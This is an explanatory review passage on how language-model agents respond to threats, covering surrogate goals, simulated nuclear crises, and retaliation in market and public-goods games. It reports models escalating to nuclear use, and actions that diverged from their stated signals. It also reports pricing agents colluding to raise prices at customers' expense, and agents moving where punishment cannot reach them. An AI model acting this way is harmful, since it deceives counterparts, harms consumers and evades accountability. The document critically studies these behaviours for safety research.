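The most direct defence against extortion is a policy of never giving in. This removes the extortionist's reason for making threats, but the protection is weaker when the extortionist loses nothing by doing harm.

The policy also fails against an extortionist that has already bound itself to carry out its threat. In the earlier example, the extortionist demands 4 and threatens a loss of 10. An agent known to pay might receive ten such demands in a year and lose 40. An agent known to refuse would lose more than that if more than four of the ten extortionists carried out their threats, and less if fewer than four did.

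A milder policy is to refuse just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. In the contract example, an agent could accept a demand for 8 only 75% of the time. The bully would then average 4.75, less than the 5 it would get by sharing equally. The agent still has to commit itself to this policy, because refusing leaves it with −5 instead of 2. The two sides also need similar ideas of a fair share. If each believes it deserves 6, each will sometimes punish the other for a demand the other thought was reasonable.

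Telling extortion from deterrence is even harder. The defender in the two-step game also threatens harm that it would otherwise have no reason to cause, so the distinction depends on who is entitled to what, and rivals often disagree about that. An agent that refused to respond to any threat would be safe from most extortion, but nobody could deter it from attacking.

Current models don't obviously have a sensible policy for responding to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary tests that some language models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones.

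### Giving threats a harmless target

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed that a principal could give its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal for others to threaten instead of what the principal cares about. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to dislike Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it dislikes the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

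In the extortion example, suppose the victim's agent pays 60% of the time and the extortionist always punishes a refusal. The principal loses 6.4 on average: 2.4 in payments and 4 in harm. With a surrogate goal that the extortionist accepts, the principal loses only the 2.4 in payments.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be made to behave this way. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled each response 20 times. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked much better. So did splitting the job into three separate steps, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

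They also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether either method made the models too eager to stop money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. It changed them less because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers as it normally would.

These results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but a surrogate goal also requires the threatener to switch to the surrogate threat. The experiments didn't test this, because no opponent chose which threat to make. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. Alice has no particular reason to switch from threatening to run adverts to threatening to burn money, because both threats are equally effective and cost her the same. Bob could encourage her by making his agent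 slightly less likely to give in to threats to run the adverts, but this could backfire if she didn't notice. If Alice would profit from running the adverts, she won't want to burn money instead.

She must also believe that the agent really minds burnt money. Once Bob has nothing to lose from it, he has a reason to secretly tell his agent to ignore it. The same doubt would arise if an attacker gave its own agent a surrogate goal for the victim's retaliation to target.

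### Making clashes less harmful

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents act that leave nobody worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. The agents don't have to agree on who should win or predict which equilibrium they would have reached.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version based on renegotiation. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful, and both programs contain compatible rules for renegotiating, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both. In the contract example, two agents that were about to fight could each get 0 instead of −5. If each still committed 30% of the time, its average result would rise from 4.1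 to 4.55.

The guarantee assumes the original programs stay fixed, but making clashes less harmful also makes aggression less risky. If the principals know that a clash now brings 0, the equilibrium rate of commitment rises from 30% to 60%. The agents then clash in 36% of encounters, and each averages only 3.2, less than before the improvement. To prevent this, the agents would have to keep treating a harmless clash as though it still brought them −5, and their principals would have to resist the temptation to change the instructions.

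## How do current language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Nobody can tell from a language model's weights how it will respond to a threat, so researchers put models in charge of invented countries, start a crisis and record what they do. One such experiment made headlines in 2026 because the models used nuclear weapons in almost every game and seldom backed down when threatened with them. The game's scoring explains much of this, so the result is weaker evidence against deterrence between AI agents than it first appears.

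### Twenty-one crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries in the games loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta has 347 and a much larger army. Alpha is the aggressor in every game.

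On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then publicly signalled its intentions and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only afterwards.

The models picked their actions from 30 options. They saw a description of each but not the number that Payne had attached to it. These are some of the steps:

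| Option | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the start line | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Threaten to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

The side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. A territorial lead of 5 won the game outright, and if neither side reached it, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more, there was a 5–15% chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the change was an accident.

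| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Share of its actions that matched its signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |

The wins exclude the three games that models played against themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, all except the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to full-scale war.

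The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the start line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

The 95% figure makes nuclear use sound more frequent than it was. The tournament contained about 650 choices, and Payne lists 28 worth 450 or more that were followed by another turn. At most another 42 could have fallen on the last turn of a game, so such choices made up between 4% and 11% of the total. Games averaged about 31 choices, so at a rate of 10%, 96% of games would include at least one such choice. The count also includes threats to destroy cities, which are worth 850, so it may slightly overstate how often anyone fired a weapon.

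### Did nuclear threats deter anyone?

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, the mildest of which is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, Payne's paper gives a rate of 18%, but an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14%. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a post for general readers, gives 25% for tactical use. These differences hardly matter with only 28 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to about 32% even if the cases were independent, and they aren't, because several come from the same game.

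These numbers mostly measure compellence, because the war was already under way when a model launched a tactical strike, and the model wanted its opponent to stop or pull back. Schelling would have expected that to be harder than keeping an opponent from starting. Payne draws the same distinction and concludes that nuclear weapons in the games were good for taking territory and poor at preventing action. The claim about territory is well supported, but the claim about prevention is doubtful because of what Payne counted as a failure.

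The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. In the other 73%, the opponent escalated or carried on as before, and Payne treats all of these threats as failures. But deterrent threats are often meant only to prevent escalation, so an opponent who carries on as before may have been deterred. In one game, Claude warned that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. If an opponent heard such a warning and kept fighting with tanks, the threat would have succeeded, but Payne would count it as a failure.

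Payne also gives no rate to compare the 25% with. If opponents step down after 10% of conventional attacks, they step down much more often after nuclear actions, but if the conventional rate is 40%, they do so less often. We can learn about the effect of the threat only from the difference between the two rates, as with *p* − *r* in the running example.

Successful deterrence is even harder to detect, because the attack never happens. In about 650 choices, one model deliberately started a full-scale nuclear war. Fear of retaliation might explain why that was so rare, but so might training that makes models reluctant to destroy cities, or the fact that threatening the cities gained nearly as much ground. The record of moves would look the same in all three cases.

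Removing the opponent's ability to retaliate is one way to separate these explanations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game roughly like this, though it was run for another purpose. Only one country has nuclear weapons, a launch wins at once, and the model makes a single decision in the last round. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs in each of three situations, when it was losing, when the sides were level, and when it was already winning comfortably. In Payne's tournament, the same model never chose full-scale war, even under extreme pressure.

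We can't attribute that contrast to deterrence, because the two games differ in too many other ways. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and set it to reason only briefly. The result still casts some doubt on Payne's suggestion that safety training left GPT-5.2 with a lasting reluctance to take the final step. Any such reluctance disappeared when the opponent was defenceless and the prompt described a board game.

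Threats were also weakened by timing, because rivals in Payne's game received each signal a turn late. On turn 19 of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, which an accident escalated into full-scale war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. It had dismissed earlier warnings as bluffs, but it could not have seen the turn-19 signal in time.

### A contest in which the higher bid wins

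Suppose one side makes a tactical nuclear strike, worth 450, on two turns in a row. An opponent that matches it on the second turn loses no ground. One that returns to the start line falls 450 behind and loses a lot of ground, and one that makes a concession loses slightly more. An opponent that threatens cities, worth 850, gains ground. Under these rules, stepping down after a nuclear strike nearly always loses ground, so it is unsurprising that few models did it. The models couldn't see these values, but they could see who gained territory after each turn.

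Another rule gave models a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. Threats to destroy cities counted as only 350 until one side had made a tactical strike, after which they counted in full. Payne designed the rule so that moving from nuclear threats to nuclear use would matter, as it does in Herman Kahn's account of escalation. But it also let a model more than double the value of its later threats to destroy cities by firing one tactical weapon.

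The largest omission is that Payne's appendices state no penalty for mutual destruction. If both sides choose full-scale nuclear war on the same turn, the game ends, and the stated scoring doesn't count dead citizens or ruined cities. Heavy fighting can reduce each side's conventional strength by up to 70% in a turn, but that matters only if there are more turns to play.

A penalty for full-scale war could change whether a losing player should launch everything. Suppose winning is worth 1 point and losing −1, and a player is certain to lose unless it launches everything, which gives it a 30% chance of winning. Launching then scores −0.4 on average, which is better than −1. If full-scale war also took 10 points from each side, launching would average −10.4, and the player would do better to accept defeat.

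Mutual assured destruction requires an outcome that both sides want to avoid. The tournament's stated scoring has no such outcome for players who care only about territory, because territory is zero-sum and one side gains whatever the other loses. All 21 games had a winner.

The briefings also pushed the models toward escalation. In the alliance scenario, the models read that three allies were watching and that backing down would set off a series of defections. A character sketch described Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from that sketch. Payne answers that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. That is a fair defence of the differences, but it doesn't explain the high level of escalation overall, because all three models worked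 from the same sketches.

The rules and briefings don't fully explain the models' behavior. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly chose to lose ground when it could have escalated, and its stated reason was to avoid a nuclear spiral. It lost all four of those games despite having more nuclear power than its opponents. Payne concludes that superior weapons are useless to a player that nobody expects to use them. In the terms of the running example, GPT-5.2 could do great harm, but its opponents' estimate of *p* was close to zero.

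### The last turn

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its highest action in a game had a median value of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one, and it won six of those eight.

Deterrence theory predicts part of this. A player that strikes on the last turn can't suffer retaliation, just as the last marksman to fire in a truel can't be shot in return. In a race for mineral rights that ended on turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that a nuclear strike might invite retaliation, made one anyway, and won.

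The theory fits other results less well. Half of the deadline games ended in a knockout more than two turns before time ran out. The games without a deadline also had a 40-turn limit that the players knew about. A player that reasoned backwards from the end would therefore have treated both kinds of game alike, but GPT-5.2 evidently treated them differently.

It is also unclear whether the deadline was responsible. The games without deadlines used three scenarios, and those with deadlines used four others that differed in more than the time limit. One told each side that its opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.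 The paper mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced. That would be better evidence, but no such game appears among the nine the paper lists as open-ended. A cleaner experiment would run each scenario twice and change only the time limit.

### When both sides are credible

When Claude played against itself, the game escalated to nuclear use even though each copy rated the other as highly credible. That mutual belief should have made both sides safer if credible threats keep the peace. Payne puts the first nuclear use on turn 4 and the end of the game on turn 7, and calls this a credibility trap, in which both sides escalate faster because each takes the other seriously.

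GPT-5.2's copies also rated each other as highly credible, yet they played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne's table lists that game as going nuclear on turn 6, so turn 4 in Claude's game may also refer to a signal rather than a strike. Each pairing played only once, and the two games used different scenarios, so the results are far too little evidence to show that mutual credibility speeds up a war.

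A model earned a high credibility rating if it did what it had signalled and pursued the goals it had stated. A model that reliably tried to take territory could therefore rate highly, even though its opponent would gain no safety by showing restraint. For deterrence to work, each copy of Claude would have had to believe that the other would escalate if attacked and stop if left alone.

Accidents made that kind of assurance harder to give, and at least one occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but no model did so. Some planned to exploit the confusion, and opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for such moments after the Cuban missile crisis, and the models could have used their public statements each turn for the same purpose.

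### Where does the escalation come from?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for countries in a simulated world. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are long out of date.

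Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to the text they are trained on. The famous books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn a bolder version of nuclear policy than officials hold. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer it as informed guesswork and don't test it.

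League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of the game they are given. They gave AI players two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute and let the players set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. They then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

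Giving Red an objective made a large difference, but arming it made no obvious one. If this result holds up, a principal could make its agent far more dangerous with one sentence of instructions. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, too few, they say, to tell whether the game or the model is responsible. Their players could also write any move instead of choosing from Payne's menu, so they don't know which change explains why their first two versions escalated less than Payne's games.

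Touchent's main finding suggests that neither explanation is enough alone. Nine models played the same game in four languages. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The objective was the same in both languages, so it can't explain the gap. In a further test, every prompt told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, where it often brought up moral costs that the prompt didn't mention.

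That fits the idea that models pick up attitudes from their training text, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons often focuses on their victims. But five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The effect appeared only in models that already hesitated to launch in English, and one of those didn't show it.

Such sensitivity would be a problem for any rival trying to estimate *p*. These launches were unprovoked, but a model's willingness to retaliate could be tested in the same way. If it varied as much, then in the running example a rival that tested the model in English and measured 93% would hold back, while a rival that tested the same model in Japanese and measured 37% would attack. The defender's principal might not know which language the model was reasoning in.

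Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. It ran each prompt about escalation in a crisis five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of these prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

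Models were much less escalatory in this benchmark than in Payne's tournament. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation, depending on the model, and none recommended actual use more than 2% of the time. In the tournament, at least 41% of choices were nuclear-level actions, although that category includes milder signals than the benchmark's threats. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. The benchmark asked for advice on one decision at a time, with no opponent to respond and no territory to win, and it always offered "no escalation" as an option.

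Newer models may behave differently, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses a game about a dispute over Greenland. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory player, but all the players, including Opus 4.7, shifted towards escalation. Neither this game nor the benchmark repeats Payne's tournament, so they don't show whether newer models would play it the same way.

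### Evidence about models, or about war?

Panda and Reddie object to treating these games as wargames. They argue that a wargame exists to study human judgment under pressure, and that a game without human players produces data about language models instead. They call it a category error to read such a game as evidence about how a real nuclear crisis would unfold.

This objection is much weaker for anyone who wants to know how AI agents treat threats, because data about language models is what they need. The related warning against reading too much into behaviour in a highly stylised setting still applies. A model given a menu of nuclear options, a territorial score and a theatrical leader may be playing the part that the prompt describes. An agent defending a company's servers would have a different part, and how it would respond to a rival's threat is a separate question.

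Language models can play thousands of games for less than it costs to assemble human experts for a few, so better experiments are feasible. League and Dawson call for designs that change one thing at a time and run often enough to give reliable statistics. For deterrence, the most useful experiment would vary only the opponent's ability to retaliate, with heavy losses for both sides if the exchange escalated out of control. The number of players also matters. Payne's briefings described allies and rivals around the world as watching, but only two models played, so a player that retaliated could build a reputation only with the opponent it was already fighting.

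## How do AI agents retaliate in markets, shared-resource games and Diplomacy?

Payne's crisis tournament had two players, and its rules never stated what a player would lose by retaliating. Other researchers have put AI agents into simpler games that specify what a punisher loses, have more than two players, or both. Language models often punish readily in these games, and some do so almost regardless of how much they lose. There is much less evidence that the prospect of punishment changes how players behave.

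### Retaliation that pays for itself

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In most tournaments, two language models competed against ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The models made 31,949 decisions in all.

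The players knew the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. That chance determines whether retaliation can deter defection. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, but if the victim then defects for the rest of the match, the defector gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. On average, nine more rounds follow when the chance of ending is 10%, three when it is 25%, and a third of a round when it is 75%. The later loss is therefore about 18, 6 or 0.7 points, which is enough to outweigh the 2-point gain when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but far too little when it is 75%.

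Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as this arithmetic suggests. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when matches were long, 77% when they were shorter and 2% when they usually ended after the first move. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves under the same conditions. Between phases of each tournament, successful players were copied in greater numbers, and GPT-4o-mini had no copies left by the end of the tournament with the shortest matches.

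The final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the fixed strategies. The models differed greatly in how soon they forgave an opponent.

| Model | Cooperates after the opponent alone defected | Cooperates after both defected | What a constant defector would earn per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 16% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 1.6 |

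The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a model's choice depends only on the previous round. Steady cooperation earns about 3, so an opponent that always defected would do slightly better against Claude than one that always cooperated, and much worse against Gemini. But the models saw the history of the match and might have responded to a constant defector more harshly than these averages suggest.

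Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints". GPT-4o-mini consistently forgave more often than Gemini, but both models' rates varied. GPT-4o-mini forgave 47% of the time in this tournament and only 16% of the time in an earlier one with matches of the same length, when most of its opponents were fixed strategies. Gemini's rate rose from 3% to 11% when the researchers kept putting a random player back into the population. This adjustment was sensible because a random player's defection doesn't help predict its next move. To predict an agent's retaliation, a rival would need to know whom the agent had been dealing with. These results come from small models that are now old, and each tournament ran only once.

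In this game, retaliating always raises the retaliator's payoff in the current round. Defecting brings 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects again, and 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates. The only risk is losing the chance to restore cooperation. In the two-step game, by contrast, the defender had to give up 3 to punish. A model that defects after a loss may simply be protecting itself, so these tournaments can't show whether it would accept a lower payoff to carry out a threat.

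### Price wars

A firm that retaliates by cutting its prices usually gives up some of its own profit. It also hurts every competitor, including those that did nothing wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, tried prices at random, and came to favour those that had led to higher profits. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically earned profits about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next several rounds. The program that cut first usually ended up worse off.

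Nobody had told these programs to punish, and they couldn't send messages. They also avoid the credibility problem of the two-step game, because they follow a rule learned from past profits instead of working out after an attack whether retaliating is worthwhile. A rival that learns alongside them adapts to that rule.

Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but it didn't disappear. The programs got about 64% of the way to monopoly profits with three firms and 56% with four. A simplified market shows why collusion is harder with more firms. Suppose customers bring in 12 per round at the high price and all buy from the cheapest firm. Two firms earn 6 each. If one undercuts the other, it gains an extra 6, and one round of price war with no profits cancels that gain. Four firms earn 3 each. If one undercuts the rest, it gains an extra 9, so the price war has to last three rounds to cancel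 the gain, and the other three firms also lose 3 each per round. Undercutting gained a firm less in Calvano's market because the firms sold slightly different products, so a cheaper rival did not take all the customers.

A published order of punishment is no help here, because a price cut can't single out one firm.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested language models as pricing agents. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense, without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how high the prices went. The researchers also measured whether passages in the models' written plans leaned towards phrases like "avoid a price war" or "start a price war", and concluded that concern about price wars helped to keep prices up. This is some of the most direct evidence that expected retaliation restrains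 language models.

### Paying to punish

In public-goods games, each player decides how much to put into a common fund, and the rules set the cost of punishing another player. Human players contributed more when they could punish one another cheaply and effectively. Several recent experiments with language models found no such increase.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested open-weight models in groups of four agents, all running the same model. In each of ten rounds, each agent received 20 points and could contribute to a shared fund, where every point returned 0.4 points to each of the four. In one version, agents could then spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others, and each point spent took 3 from the target. Among the nine models with usable comparisons, the option to punish lowered final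 contributions in four, in one case by 53% of the endowment. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

The typical model spent 2.5 points per agent per round on punishment. Each point spent does three points of harm, so the total loss is 10 points per agent, counting both the spending and the harm. Full cooperation would raise each agent's earnings from 20 to 32 points, so punishment on this scale would use up most of the 12-point gain.

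Punishment also had less room to raise contributions than it does among people. Without it, eight of the eleven models with complete results still contributed at least 78% of the endowment in the last round, whereas people's contributions usually decline to about 15%. A group with few free riders has little to gain from a deterrent, and much of its punishment is likely to hit agents that are already cooperating.

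*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found agents punishing contributors. The agents all came from one family of models, in different sizes, and contributed slightly less when they had the option to punish. There was almost no link between being punished and punishing back, whereas people in Nikiforakis's experiment punished back about a quarter of the time. That would make feuds less likely, but agents that barely react to punishment may also be hard to deter.

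The same paper tested whether models reason backwards from the end of a game, which would lead them to contribute nothing in the last round. Even when told which round was last, the largest model kept contributing at all but one randomness setting. Selten's chain-store argument relies on this backward reasoning, so it would have little force among agents like these. It may have more among stronger models, since the paper cites a report that frontier models defect in the final round.

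### Free riders that go where nobody can punish them

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents could avoid punishment altogether. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose to join either a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied a group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Members of the group that allowed punishments and rewards had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on them. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

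At these rates, punishment could deter free riding. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only about 4.6, so free riding saves it about 15.4. By spending one token each, the other six could remove 18 tokens from a free rider, more than it saved.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
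| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |

The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. One of them, o1-mini, contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its choices. In its explanations, it wrote that the group without sanctions couldn't enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn the most. A threat can't deter a rival that can keep its profit and move where it can't be punished. An AI agent might do this by opening an account on a platform that doesn't share its records.

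Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that every model used rewards more than punishments, and they question whether language models understand deterrence. The result is weak evidence on that point, because none of the four ordinary models tested produced any free riders, so agents running those models met nobody who clearly deserved punishment. Rewards were also better for the group, since a reward moves a token from one agent to another while a punishment destroys four. Putting one determined free rider among six copies of Llama would be a much better test.

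### A threat that almost nobody carried out

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied punishment by third parties. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs, never with the same partner twice. One agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received double the amount given. The donor saw how much the recipient had given to another agent in the previous round, along with a little about earlier partners. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and passed its strategies on to six newcomers, and this continued for ten generations. In a second version, a donor could also spend any number of units to take twice as many away from the recipient.

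The option to punish made groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents somewhat richer and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer, but made little difference to groups of GPT-4o agents. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, the GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and the Claude agents in 0.06%.

Claude's figure works out to about four punishments in about 7,200 encounters. Twelve agents playing 12 rounds have 72 encounters, each generation played the game twice, and there were five runs of ten generations. Successful deterrence would also produce few punishments, since a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. The prompt had warned Claude's agents that others might punish them, and that may have been enough to make them more generous.

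The improvement could plausibly be due to chance, because Claude's results varied widely between runs of the same game and each version had only five runs. In the version without punishment, three runs developed strong cooperation and two didn't, apparently because the first generation gave slightly less in those two. Slightly more generous first generations in a couple of runs could therefore account for the improvement.

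Claude's agents also had a better way to punish, which was to give less to a stingy recipient. This hurts the recipient and saves the donor's own units, so an agent that can do it has little reason to spend units on causing harm. One of Claude's later strategies cut donations to anyone who had given less than 24% in the last round.

### Does the price of punishment matter to a language model?

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied how much it took to punish another player, in a game that was not about deterrence. An observer with 10 points watched one player divide 30 points with another. The splits ranged from 15 each to 20 and 10. The observer could then do nothing or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The study compared 4,068 agents, running four models, with 1,159 people.

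People punished less when they had to give up more points to do it. The models punished more often than people overall, and most were less sensitive to the number of points required. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were more sensitive to it than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to give up more points. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from equal to 16 to 14. An observer that gives up 9 points at that split loses nearly everything it has to take 16 points from someone who kept one more than a fair share.

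An agent like this would be well suited to making threats. It mostly leaves fair players alone and nearly always punishes unfair ones, so the difference between *p* and *r* is large, even when it must give up a lot to punish. But because it punishes even slight unfairness, a small error in its information could make it mistake a fair split for an unfair one and punish an innocent player just as severely.

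Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used much the same game in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. They report that agents generally took the price into account, but that DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored it. The two papers share two authors, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

Other work suggests that reasoning makes models less willing to punish. In the games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones and also enforced cooperation less. In one game, a model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back, and can then give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. The game ends there, so the model gains nothing by punishing. Liu and colleagues' reasoning models, however, punished far more than people did, perhaps partly because the prompts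 asked them to report their feelings first. The models punished less when the researchers removed that question.

Retaliation builds a reputation only if observers take it into account. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated a human experiment in which people trusted someone more after seeing that person pay to punish selfishness. GPT-4o agents without assigned personalities punished every time. But when other agents decided whom to trust, they treated punishers and non-punishers alike unless the prompt told them to consider the partner's past behaviour. An agent that accepted a loss to impress rivals like these would gain no reputation from it.

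*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) comes closer to a test of deterrence because it varies how much the punisher and the target each lose, and lets strategies spread through a population. When the prompt gave no figures for these losses, a defecting strategy had taken over by the second round of copying. When the target lost 6 and the punisher lost 1, a strategy of cooperating and punishing took over instead. But the agents largely followed strategies that the researchers had assigned. The result therefore shows which strategies spread at given levels of loss, but not whether an agent left to itself would accept a loss to punish another.

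No potential attacker in these experiments learns how much the defender would lose by retaliating before choosing whether to attack. In Liu and colleagues' game, the software fixed every split in advance, so the threat of punishment could not have deterred anybody. A simple experiment could fill this gap. Two agents would play the two-step game, and researchers would set the defender's loss from retaliating at 3, 1, 0.01, 0 or −1 (a gain) and tell both agents. They would record attacks, retaliation and strikes on rivals that had not attacked. Agents that follow Selten's reasoning would change their behavior abruptly around zero, while agents like DeepSeek-V3 would hardly change theirs, and attackers would have to know which kind they faced. If anyone has run this test on language models, the result is not widely known.

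### Seven powers on one board

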